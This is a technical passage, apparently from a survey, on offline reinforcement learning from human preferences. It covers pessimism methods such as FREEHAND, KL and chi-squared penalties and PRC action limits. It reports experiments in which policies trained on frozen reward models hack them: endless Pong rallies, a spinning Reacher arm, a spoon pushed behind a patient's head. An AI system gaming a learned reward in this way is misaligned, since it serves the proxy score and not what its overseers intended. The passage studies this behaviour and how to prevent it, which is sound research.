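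The robot in the earlier example strides in 60% of the data, shuffles in 39.5% and lunges in 0.5%, for true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Suppose the labels determine the reward gap between striding and shuffling, but only one comparison includes a lunge, and a careless labeller preferred it to a stride. The candidate functions may score the lunge anywhere from 1 below the stride to 1 above. The best-fitting function scores it 1 above, which gives that label a log-likelihood of −0.31. A function that scores it 1 below gives −1.31, so a slack of at least 1 keeps both functions in the set.

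A learner that maximises the best-fitting reward function lunges every time and earns nothing. Under the least favourable function, always lunging falls 0.80 short of the data, while always striding beats the data by 0.19. FREEHAND's exact solution strides 99.5% of the time and lunges 0.5% of the time. The recorded robots lunge equally often, so the uncertain reward for lunging cancels when the policy is compared with the data. More labels would resolve the uncertainty. If 100 people compared a lunge with a stride and 73 preferred the stride, a function that scored the lunge 1 above the stride would trail the best fit by 46 in log-likelihood, and any slack below 46 would exclude it.

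Zhan and colleagues' main theorem compares the result with any target policy $\pi_{\text{tar}}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{c\, C_r^2\, \kappa^2 \log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons and $c$ a fixed constant. The other terms need more explanation:

- $C_r$ measures coverage. For each candidate reward function, divide its error on the target's advantage over the reference by its root-mean-square error on the recorded comparisons. $C_r$ is the largest such ratio, or zero if none is positive. With the recorded trajectories as the reference, it is at most the square root of the per-trajectory coverage, and it can be much smaller.
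- $\mathcal{N}$ counts how many noticeably different sets of predictions the candidate functions can make. If reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, $\log \mathcal{N}$ grows roughly in proportion to $d$.
- $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the preference curve. For the Bradley-Terry formula it is about 5 when trajectory rewards span a range of 1, about 150 for a range of 5 and about 22,000 for a range of 10.

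The number of comparisons needed grows with $\kappa^2$, so widening the range of trajectory rewards from 1 to 5 multiplies that number by about 870. Learning from long trajectories with large total rewards therefore takes many more comparisons.

The theorem also allows targets other than the best policy. If the target is the reference itself, $C_r$ is zero, and the theorem implies that FREEHAND's policy is at least as good as the recorded behaviour. A learner that maximises the best-fitting reward has no such guarantee. The theorem assumes that the true reward is among the candidates. When the transitions are unknown, FREEHAND also plans for the least favourable transitions consistent with the logs, and the bound gains a second term that grows with the horizon and the range of rewards.

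In the example where it's impossible to tell from the labels whether $a$ or $b$ is the good action, the confidence set always contains both possibilities. FREEHAND then returns a policy that earns 1 in either case, which is the most that any policy can guarantee.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) had earlier proved a similar guarantee for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. In their case the candidates form an ellipsoid around the best-fitting weights $\hat\theta$, and the least favourable value has a formula:

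$$\min_{\theta} \; \theta^\top v = \hat\theta^\top v - w \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}.$$

The vector $v$ is the difference between the policy's average features and the reference's, $w$ is the size of the ellipsoid, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the features differed between the compared clips. Suppose the clips differed widely in speed (a variance of 1) but hardly in torque (0.01), and the two varied independently. The penalty for moving the policy's average torque by one unit is then ten times the penalty for moving its average speed by one unit. A robot that runs faster than any in the recordings may receive only a modest penalty, since the labels determine the value of speed fairly well. Pessimism about rewards can therefore allow unfamiliar actions, but this is justified only to the extent that the assumed features can be trusted.

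### Why the planning step is hard

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the planning step is computationally hard in general. When there is a single reward function and rewards add up over steps, dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step. FREEHAND allows rewards that depend on the whole trajectory, so the best action can depend on everything that came before. With two actions per step, a 20-step trajectory has about a million possible action sequences. Even when rewards do add up over steps, each policy has its own least favourable reward function, so changing the policy can change the reward function used to evaluate it. With neural networks, finding that function is a hard optimisation problem.

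Their practical version replaces the confidence set with a weighted loss:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big( J(\pi; r) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r] + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}(r) \Big).$$

Training alternates between two updates. The first adjusts the reward network to fit the labels while lowering the policy's score relative to the recordings, and the second adjusts the policy to raise that score. The theorem covers the exact solution, which these alternating gradient steps may not find. *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) argues more broadly that offline preference methods often lack tractable algorithms, and proposes a conservative planner.

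An engineer could instead fit one reward model and pass its scores to a standard offline algorithm with built-in pessimism. But the algorithm treats the scores as observed rewards, so its pessimism does not account for errors in them. Tu and colleagues argue that overestimated rewards undermine this pessimism by making stitched paths look better than they are.

### What a KL penalty does to a rare action

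The KL penalty is much easier to use, since it adds one term to the training objective. Its optimum for a single decision, as in the three-action robot, is the clone's probability times $e^{\hat r/\alpha}$, divided by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this policy $\pi_\alpha$. Substituting $\hat r(a) = \alpha \ln\big(Z\,\pi_\alpha(a)/\pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\big)$ into the objective gives

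$$\sum_a \pi(a)\hat r(a) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{clone}}) = \alpha \ln Z - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\alpha).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\alpha$.

Now suppose all actions have the same true reward, but the reward model overrates one of them by 1, and the clone takes that action with probability 0.001. With $\alpha = 0.1$, its weight is $0.001 \times e^{10}$, or about 22, against 0.999 for all the others combined, so the trained policy takes it about 96% of the time. Optimisation has succeeded here, because the policy gains 0.96 in learned reward and incurs a penalty of only 0.64.

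If the learned rewards span a range $R$, the penalty guarantees that no action's probability grows by more than a factor of $e^{R/\alpha}$. With $R = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, however, that factor is about 22,000.

### A steeper penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, conclude that the KL penalty is too weak and add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence,

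$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{clone}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a)}\right] - 1.$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a very large ratio adds little to it. With a chi-squared penalty of weight $\beta/2$ and no KL term, the optimal policy for one decision is

$$\pi(a) = \pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\left[1 + \frac{\hat r(a) - \bar r}{\beta}\right],$$

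where $\bar r$ is the clone's average learned reward. (If a bracket would be negative, that action gets probability zero and the others adjust.) An action's probability now rises in a straight line with its learned reward instead of exponentially. With $\beta = 0.1$, the overrated action goes from 0.1% to 1.1%, where the KL penalty let it reach 96%.

The chi-squared divergence is also tied directly to the reward model's reliability. Let $g$ be the reward model's error after fixing a zero point. Rewriting an average over the policy as a weighted average over the clone and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

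$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|g| = \mathbb{E}_{\text{clone}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{clone}}}|g|\right] \le \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{clone}})}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{clone}}[g^2]}.$$

The last factor is the typical error on familiar actions, which training can make small. In the example, it is about 0.032. For the policy trained with the KL penalty, the first factor is about 30, so the bound is 0.96, which is also how much the reward model overrates that policy. For the policy trained with the chi-squared penalty, the first factor is only 1.05.

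Huang and colleagues build the chi-squared penalty into χPO, a variant of DPO. DPO scores each response by the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probability and the reference's, and χPO adds the ratio itself to that logarithm. They keep some KL penalty because chi-squared alone can set a probability to exactly zero, which breaks the formula that lets DPO work without a reward model. The number of comparisons χPO needs to match a target policy is proportional to $1 + \chi^2$ for that target. Without pessimism, the number depends on the worst-covered policy the learner could choose. Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for the two-step pipeline with a chi-squared penalty.

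They also give an example in which data are too scarce. The data contain $n$ comparisons, and half of the recorded responses are a familiar answer worth 0.5. Two rare answers each have probability $1/(2n)$, one worth 1 and the other 0, and all remaining answers are worth 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the reward model may then swap their values. If it does, a policy trained with any KL weight up to $1/(2\ln n)$ loses about 0.25 or more compared with always giving the familiar answer. A larger weight avoids the bad rare answer but leaves more probability on the other worthless ones. With 1,000 comparisons, the loss is about 0.03 at the best KL weight and about 0.003 at the best weight for χPO's mixed penalty. In a more elaborate construction, every choice of KL weight fails.

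The best weight $\beta$ depends on the target's coverage and value, which the learner doesn't know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to select $\beta$ from data. A default choice gives a weaker guarantee. The theorem also treats a whole response as one action, and its bound still contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

### Rare but enormous errors

A small KL divergence is reassuring only if the reward model's errors are rarely extreme. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors with a *heavy tail*, where the probability of exceeding a level $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the clone produces outputs that score above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A policy that produces them with probability $1/t$ gains about 1 or more in average score. Its KL divergence from the clone is approximately

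$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{1/t}{1/t^3} = \frac{2\ln t}{t},$$

which is 0.014 for $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.00003 for $t$ of one million. By accepting rarer and more extreme outputs, the policy can gain any amount of learned reward at almost no cost. If scores followed a normal distribution, the same strategy would cost about $t/2$, which grows with $t$.

Such a policy behaves like the clone almost all the time, so its true reward stays close to the clone's while its learned reward can grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A chi-squared penalty is harder to exploit because, by the same Cauchy-Schwarz argument, the gain in any score is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the score's standard deviation under the clone. In the example, the policy's chi-squared divergence is about $t$, so more extreme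 outputs incur a larger penalty.

Kwa and colleagues also show that if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. They admit that independence seems to fail in practice. A bounded reward model rules out the catastrophe, and even without a bound, training might not find the low-divergence policies that cause it.

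They found little sign of heavy tails in current reward models. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, were roughly normally distributed on text written by a chatbot, though less clearly so on random tokens. They also searched directly for high-scoring text, but a policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in score at a KL divergence of 13.

### Penalising visits instead of choices

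Both penalties so far compare the probabilities of actions, which is enough when the policy makes only one decision. Over many steps, small changes in action can lead to states that the clone almost never visits. Suppose a clone steps left or right with equal probability, and a trained policy steps left 60% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.02 per step. But after 400 steps, the policy is on average 80 places to the left of the start, which is four standard deviations from the clone's average position.

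Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore propose penalising the chi-squared divergence between the distributions of state-action pairs that the policies visit. They assume that learned and true reward have a positive correlation $\rho$ on the clone's visits. If $\Delta J$ and $\Delta \hat J$ are the policy's improvements over the clone in average true and learned reward, and $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards on the clone's visits, then

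$$\frac{\Delta J}{\sigma} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta \hat J}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(d^\pi \,\|\, d^{\text{clone}})}\right).$$

This is because the standardised learned reward is the sum of $\rho$ times the standardised true reward and an uncorrelated remainder. The policy can raise its average remainder only by moving its visits away from the clone's, and the chi-squared divergence limits the size of that increase. If the correlation is 0.9, learned reward improves by one standard deviation and the divergence is 4, then true reward must improve by at least 0.14 standard deviations. If the divergence is 6 instead, the lower bound is negative and true reward may have fallen.

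Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action choices alone can give a bound of this kind. In their example, a policy doses insulin for a simulated diabetes patient, and the hand-written training objective gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the original in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. With the best penalty weights, the KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −73,400, slightly worse than the original policy's −72,600. The chi-squared penalty on visits gave −47,600, not far below the −43,400 from training on the true reward. Training without a penalty gave −599,000.

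For single-turn chatbots, penalising visits and penalising choices are equivalent, because each state contains all the earlier text. In robot control, nobody can calculate the divergence between visits directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the policy's visits from the clone's. This introduces errors and requires running the policy in the environment.

The assumed correlation is also a problem for preference learning, because a reward model can fit the labels without having that correlation. In the example where every recorded trajectory earned 1 in both worlds, a reward model that fits the labels perfectly could have a correlation of −1 with the true reward.

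### Forbidding rare actions

Xu and colleagues describe PRC's hard limit as optimising over policies "supported on an explicitly constrained action space". For discrete actions, the idea amounts to a *support constraint* that allows an action only if the clone gives it at least some probability $p$. As a penalty, it has this form:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_h \hat r(s_h,a_h) - C_p(s_h,a_h)\Big], \qquad C_p(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \pi_{\text{clone}}(a|s) \ge p, \\ \infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

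The objective has to subtract the penalty, because adding it would reward forbidden actions infinitely. A policy that gives any probability to a forbidden action in a state it visits scores minus infinity. Within the allowed set the penalty is zero, so the policy can maximise the learned reward.

A threshold of $p = 0.01$ completely removes the overrated action, which has probability 0.001. It would also remove that action if it really were better by 1, and the learner would then lose a full point of true reward. The table shows how often the trained policy takes an action whose learned reward is 1 above all the others, depending on how often the clone takes it. Lower percentages are better if the action is overrated but worse if it is truly good.

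| Rule | Clone takes it 0.1% of the time | Clone takes it 2% of the time | Clone takes it 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 96% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| KL penalty, $\alpha = 0.43$ | 1% | 17% | 53% |
| Chi-squared penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 1.1% | 22% | 100% |
| Support constraint, $p = 0.01$ | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A KL weight large enough to restrain the rarest action also restrains the most common one, while the chi-squared penalty distinguishes between them much better. The support constraint is best at excluding the rarest action but does nothing to restrain an overrated action just above the threshold.

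For a single decision, the constraint ensures that the policy makes no allowed action more than $1/p$ times as likely as it is under the clone. The policy's average reward error is therefore at most $1/\sqrt{p}$ times the typical error on the clone's actions. With $p = 0.01$, that factor is 10, however extreme the learned rewards are. The corresponding limit for the KL penalty grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

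The threshold also has to suit the number of actions. If a clone gave 200 actions equal probability, a threshold of 0.01 would forbid all of them. For continuous torques, every exact action has probability zero, so the rule needs a minimum probability density or a permitted region around the clone's output.

A smaller action set may also make the search easier. If 3 of 10 actions pass the threshold at each step, the number of 20-step action sequences falls from $10^{20}$ to about 3.5 billion. The bounds in this section don't measure that benefit. The FREEHAND and χPO theorems assume that the learner finds the exact optimum, and Laidlaw and colleagues' inequality applies to whatever policy training returns.

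### A finite bound over whole trajectories

For discrete actions, the support constraint also limits how much more likely a whole trajectory can become. A trajectory's probability is the product of the starting state's probability, the transition probabilities and the action probabilities. The first two are the same for both policies and cancel in the ratio:

$$\frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{d^{\text{clone}}(\tau)} = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_h|s_h)}{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a_h|s_h)} \le \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^H = p^{-H}.$$

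Each factor is at most $1/p$, because the numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is at least $p$. Without the constraint, a policy could choose an action that has zero probability under the clone, and the ratio would be infinite.

Even so, the finite bound can be very large. With $p = 0.2$, which allows at most five actions per state, and $H = 20$, it is $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion. FREEHAND's theorem depends on the square root of per-trajectory coverage, so this factor could be as large as about 9.8 million. Dividing it by the square root of a million comparisons, the number in each of PRC's robot datasets, leaves nearly 10,000, before including $\kappa$ and the other factors. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 per step, the total rewards of two 20-step clips can differ by at most 40, so a guarantee of that size is uninformative.

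This is a worst case, and a particular policy may have much better coverage. If the clone takes the target's action 90% of the time at every step, the ratio for the target's trajectory is only $(1/0.9)^{20}$, or about 8. The constraint doesn't guarantee such coverage, though. In the left-right example, it allows a policy that always steps left, since the clone steps left half the time. Each of that policy's actions is familiar, but after 20 steps it is in a place that the clone reaches about once in a million attempts.

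The bound also compares the policy with the clone, although the labels come from the recordings. If half of the recordings end in $a, b$ and half in $b, a$, a clone that uses only the current state also produces $a, a$, so a threshold of 0.2 allows that ending. The policy's ratio to the clone on $a, a$ is at most 4, but its ratio to the data is infinite because no recording ends that way.

Limiting the distribution of whole trajectories would exclude more of this drift. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) restricts the learner to policies whose trajectory distribution lies within a set Hellinger distance of the clone's. The squared distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It is 0.999 between the left-right clone and a policy that always steps left for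 20 steps, so any reasonably small limit rules that policy out. The paper's guarantee requires recordings of an optimal expert. The permitted region then shrinks as recordings accumulate and still contains the best policy with high probability. The method also collects new preferences during training, which can correct a mistaken reward. With a fixed set of comparisons and recordings of mediocre behaviour, an equally tight limit could exclude the improvements that the preferences were meant to teach.

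## Experiments that freeze a reward model and train a new policy on it

The theorems don't estimate how often a well-fitted reward model misleads a policy in practice. The most direct test is to freeze a reward model, train a new policy on it, and compare the reward the model assigns to the policy with the true reward the policy earns. In the experiments below, the labels were usually generated by a program from a known true reward. New policies often fail this test, even when an earlier policy trained alongside the same reward model did well.

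### Fixed comparisons in Atari games

Christiano and colleagues ran an early version of the test while removing parts of their method one at a time. In one variant, they collected comparisons only at the start of training, when the clips still came from an untrained policy. They used 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

The resulting reward models captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes produced bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies repeated the same sequence of moves indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the policy reaching situations, as it improves, that the early comparisons don't cover. An untrained Pong player loses far more points than it wins, so the early clips probably contained little evidence about winning.

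That result could reflect the poor quality of random play as data more than any weakness of frozen reward models. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used much better data, with labels that covered the whole course of a successful training run. They first trained agents on nine games with 6,800 simulated labels, 500 at the start and the rest during training. They then froze the reward model from each game's best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps.

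The new agents had a finished reward model from the start of training, but they did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the training curves for these three games, which show one run each, the learned reward rises while the game score collapses. Agents that kept receiving new labels sometimes had a similar phase, especially when the labels were noisy, but they recovered. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent hacking only when the feedback was frozen.

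### How joint training hides the fault

Suppose a reward model overrates ten unfamiliar behaviours, and an agent that trains alongside it discovers three of them. New labels correct those three errors, so the agent ends up behaving well, but the other seven remain because the agent never tried those behaviours. If the reward model is then frozen, a new agent trained on it from different starting weights may find one of the seven, and no new labels will correct the error. The first agent's success is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is accurate for behaviours that agent never tried.

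McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this problem in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They call the agent that trains alongside the reward model the *sampler* and the new agent later trained on it the *relearner*. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, while the sampler's training varied from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training length, they trained ten reward models and five relearners per reward model. Samplers that trained longer performed better, but the relearners performed worse.

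They hypothesise that a well-trained sampler produces mostly good running, so few comparisons show how to get from bad movement to good. A relearner starts with random movement, where the reward model is a poor guide. The experiment compares only true returns, so it can't show whether the relearners hacked the reward or just got stuck. If they got stuck, starting the policy as a copy of the clone might help, because it would start with behaviour that the labels cover. The effect did not appear in a small grid world, so it may depend on the task.

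In a second grid experiment, the relearners could not fail by getting stuck, because McKinney and colleagues calculated each one's near-optimal policy directly from the learned reward instead of searching for it. A wall with a narrow gap divided the grid in two, and the true reward favoured staying in the inside half. With a single reward network, some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, but almost as many did substantially worse and earned almost no true reward. The samplers had rarely gone outside, and the networks sometimes scored places there higher than anywhere inside.

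Averaging five reward networks removed these failures, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The networks make different errors where data are scarce, so their average has fewer extreme values. If the errors were independent, averaging would cut their standard deviation by more than half.

### Accurate reward models that rank the wrong policy first

The two-step pipeline normally has no sampler, because the comparisons exist before policy training begins. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this arrangement, which PRC's unregularised baseline also uses, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They recorded a policy trained on the true reward while replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. For their largest dataset, they compared every pair among 324 recordings, which gave 52,326 noise-free labels. They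 then froze the reward model and trained a new policy on it for a million steps.

In Reacher, a robot arm must move its fingertip to a target. In the other two tasks, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on the patient's arm. The table compares the new policy with a reference policy trained on the true reward, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | Learned reward, new / reference | True reward, new / reference | Success rate, new / reference |
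|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The new policy has a higher learned reward than the reference policy in every task, so its low true reward isn't due to a failure to optimize the learned reward. The reward model ranks the worse policy first, even though it predicts over 90% of unseen comparisons correctly.

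In Reacher, the new policy folds up the arm and spins it. Joint speed is not part of the true reward, but in the recordings it was slightly higher in states with high reward, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight. The new policy reached speeds far beyond those in the recordings, so even a small weight produced a large score. In Feeding, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most recordings, and from there the signed distance to the mouth predicts reward about as well as the absolute distance does. The reward model used the signed distance, so the policy pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

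Reward models can make such mistakes even without preference labels. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward network trained directly on true rewards. The network nearly matched those rewards in training, but it relied on a spurious feature and gave quite different values when the environment changed.

Tien and colleagues greatly improved policies on Reacher by removing the reward model's inputs that don't affect the true reward. This didn't help in Feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs. They also added label noise by sampling labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which made fewer than 3% of them wrong. The reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies performed far worse.

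HalfCheetah was a partial exception. With 780 comparisons, the new policy hacked the reward. Its learned reward was higher than the reference's (1,608 against 1,101), but its true reward was lower (1,627 against 3,447). With 52,326 comparisons, the reward model correctly ranked the reference higher (816 against 191), but the new policy's true reward was still only 1,237 because the search had failed to find a policy with high learned reward. Tien and colleagues attribute the better reward model to the simplicity of the task, in which the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. McKinney and colleagues measured only true reward on the same robot, which does not distinguish between these two failures.

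### Later tests in control tasks

Later work shows that frozen reward models can also succeed. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports tests on two simulated walking robots. With a standard reward model, new agents did worse, equally well or better than agents trained alongside the reward model, depending on the number of labels. When the reward model also encoded how the environment responds to actions, new agents came close to or exceeded both the jointly trained agents and agents trained on the true reward.

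*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a flawed hand-written reward and learns a correction from preferences. The method repeatedly trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, so the preference labels cover the faults that each policy exploits. New policies trained on the frozen, repaired rewards with different random seeds were near-optimal in simulated traffic control, blood-glucose control and pandemic management.

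Training for longer improved the pandemic policy further. But in glucose control, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the researchers had used while repairing the reward. They recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. The two-step pipeline has no earlier step count to match, because it fits the reward model without training a policy.

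New data can also make a reward model worse. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests agents trained on a reward model frozen after an early phase of learning. Freezing was enough where the early data already captured the true reward, but it led to hacking and collapse in a grid world called Absent Supervisor. Continuing to update the reward model would not have solved the problem, because the observed rewards included a bonus for hacking, which the model would have learned to predict.

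Even correct new labels do not always produce a good policy. Tien and colleagues repeatedly sampled ten trajectories from their latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old recordings, and updated both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model still had a low test error, but the policy performed poorly. They call this a preliminary exploration, but it suggests that the recovery Ibarz and colleagues saw in Atari games may not happen everywhere.

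### Missing behaviour or a wrong reward

Restricting actions can't correct a wrong reward for behaviour that the recordings contain. Tien and colleagues' measurements help to separate this problem from that of behaviour missing from the recordings. They used EPIC, which measures the distance between reward functions while ignoring differences, such as scale, that don't affect which policy is best. A distance of $d$ corresponds to a correlation of $1 - 2d^2$ between the learned and true rewards after adjusting for those differences. The table gives these correlations, first on the recordings and then on the states and actions that occurred during policy training.

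| Reward model | Correlation on the recordings | Correlation during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Large network, from a test of network size | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Feeding, food visible to the reward model | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Feeding, food hidden from the reward model | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The large network was accurate on the recordings but useless in the states the policy reached, so keeping the policy near the recordings could help a great deal. When the food was hidden from the reward model, the model was wrong even on the recordings, because its input included how close the spoon was to the mouth but not whether the spoon held any food. The policy learned to bring the spoon to the mouth while spilling the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. When the reward model had information about the food, the success rate was 97%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without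 information about the food, so only the reward model needed it. Restricting the policy's actions can't give the reward model this information, although keeping the policy close to recordings of competent feeding would limit the damage.

Better labels can correct some errors without any new recordings. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces grid tasks in which the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success, so a reward model may learn to reward still water itself, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere.

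In a task with lava in the way, standard reward learning gave an average true return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8, because the reward model learned the wrong goal in some runs. Chen and colleagues' method chose more informative recordings to compare and sorted them into a full ranking. With the same number of comparisons, it raised the average to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical evidence is not particularly strong.

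Other failures involve familiar actions in unfamiliar sequences. Some of the Reacher recordings used entirely random torques, so no single torque was outside the data, but the recordings lacked the long run of torques that builds up extreme speed. A support constraint with a low threshold could allow each of those torques, just as it allowed the left-right policy to keep stepping left. A tight limit around the clone's usual torque might prevent the spin, but Tien and colleagues did not test one.

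The Atari failures may be of a similar kind. Ibarz and colleagues' reward model received only screen images, not the agent's actions. Its summed rewards generally matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and Ibarz and colleagues attribute some of the hacking to rewards assigned to slightly wrong moments. An agent could collect such a reward repeatedly without completing the move that scores. The recordings might contain all the individual screens, and then restricting actions would help only if the repetition needed unusual moves. In Christiano and colleagues' Pong test, a strict limit on actions would have been worse than the hacking, since it would have confined the agent to something like random play.

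Tien and colleagues tested a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. They trained a second network to distinguish recorded behaviour from the policy's, froze it, and subtracted its estimate of the divergence between the two from the learned reward. None of the four penalty weights they tried, from 0.01 to 10, helped. They concluded that the policy had hacked the combined score, because the second network gave the policy another learned function to exploit. A hard limit on actions avoids that problem because it adds no term to the reward.

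## Experiments on restricting actions in simulated robots

PRC, the method of Xu and colleagues, builds a hard limit into the robot's controls so that the policy cannot produce a forbidden torque. On simulated robots, this worked far better than training with no restriction, and better overall than a KL penalty. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from preventing reward hacking, because many of the unrestricted runs never produced behaviour that scored well even under the reward model.

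### How PRC works

The method changes only the last step of the pipeline:

1. Fit a reward model to the preference labels.
2. Fit a deterministic clone $\pi_0$, which outputs one set of torques for each state.
3. Choose a radius $r$. In each state, the new policy outputs an offset $a'$ with one component per torque, each between $-r$ and $r$.
4. Add the offset to the clone's torques, and move any torque beyond the robot's limits back to the nearest permitted value.
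5. Apply the result in the simulator, score it with the reward model, and train the offset policy by reinforcement learning.

In symbols, the robot's action is

$$a = \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{A}}\big(\pi_0(s) + a'\big), \qquad a' \in [-r, r]^N,$$

where $N$ is the number of torques and $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{A}}$ is the move back to the limits. With $r = 0.2$, if the clone would apply a torque of 0.5 at one hinge, the policy can choose anything from 0.3 to 0.7. If the clone would apply 0.95, the policy can choose from 0.75 to 1, and every offset above 0.05 gives the same torque of 1. Over that three-eighths of the range, changing the offset has no effect, so the learner gets no information about which way to adjust it.

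The reinforcement learning algorithm needs no modification because it treats the offsets as its actions. Xu and colleagues suggest PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC). PPO collects new trajectories for each update, while SAC stores past steps and reuses them. SAC trains a *critic*, a network that estimates the total future reward after an action, and shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. It also adds a bonus for randomness to keep the policy exploring.

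The radius controls how pessimistic the method is. At $r = 0$ the policy is the clone. At $r = 2$ it can reach every torque between −1 and 1 from any starting point, so the restriction no longer has any effect.

### The precedent in learning from logs

The idea of making small adjustments to imitated actions comes from offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) introduced batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which trains a generative model to produce actions like the recorded ones. In each state, BCQ draws several candidate actions from this model, uses a second network to shift each one by a small bounded amount, and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

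Xu and colleagues cite BCQ's good results as evidence that limits of this kind work in practice. That evidence is indirect, because BCQ learns only from logs and uses its limit to guard against value estimates that it can't test. PRC's policy acts in the simulator, and only its reward is uncertain. A limit that helps with value estimates might not help much when the reward is wrong, so PRC needs its own experiments.

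The methods also represent the recorded actions differently, which matters when the recordings contain two different ways of doing the same thing. BCQ draws several candidate actions and can adjust each one, while PRC has one centre per state.

### How the box relates to a KL penalty

An early version of the paper, from December 2023, derives the box from the KL penalty. The divergence between the policy and the clone has two parts:

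$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{clone}}) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\log \pi(a|s)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\log \pi_{\text{clone}}(a|s)].$$

If the clone's probabilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each torque, the second part of the divergence grows with the square of the distance from the centre. Moving one torque 0.2 from the centre adds 2 to the divergence, and moving it by 1 adds 50. With a weight of $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalties are 0.2 and 5. The reward model's scores lie between −1 and 1, so no single step could offset a penalty of 5, but an unusual torque that leads to hundreds of overrated steps could.

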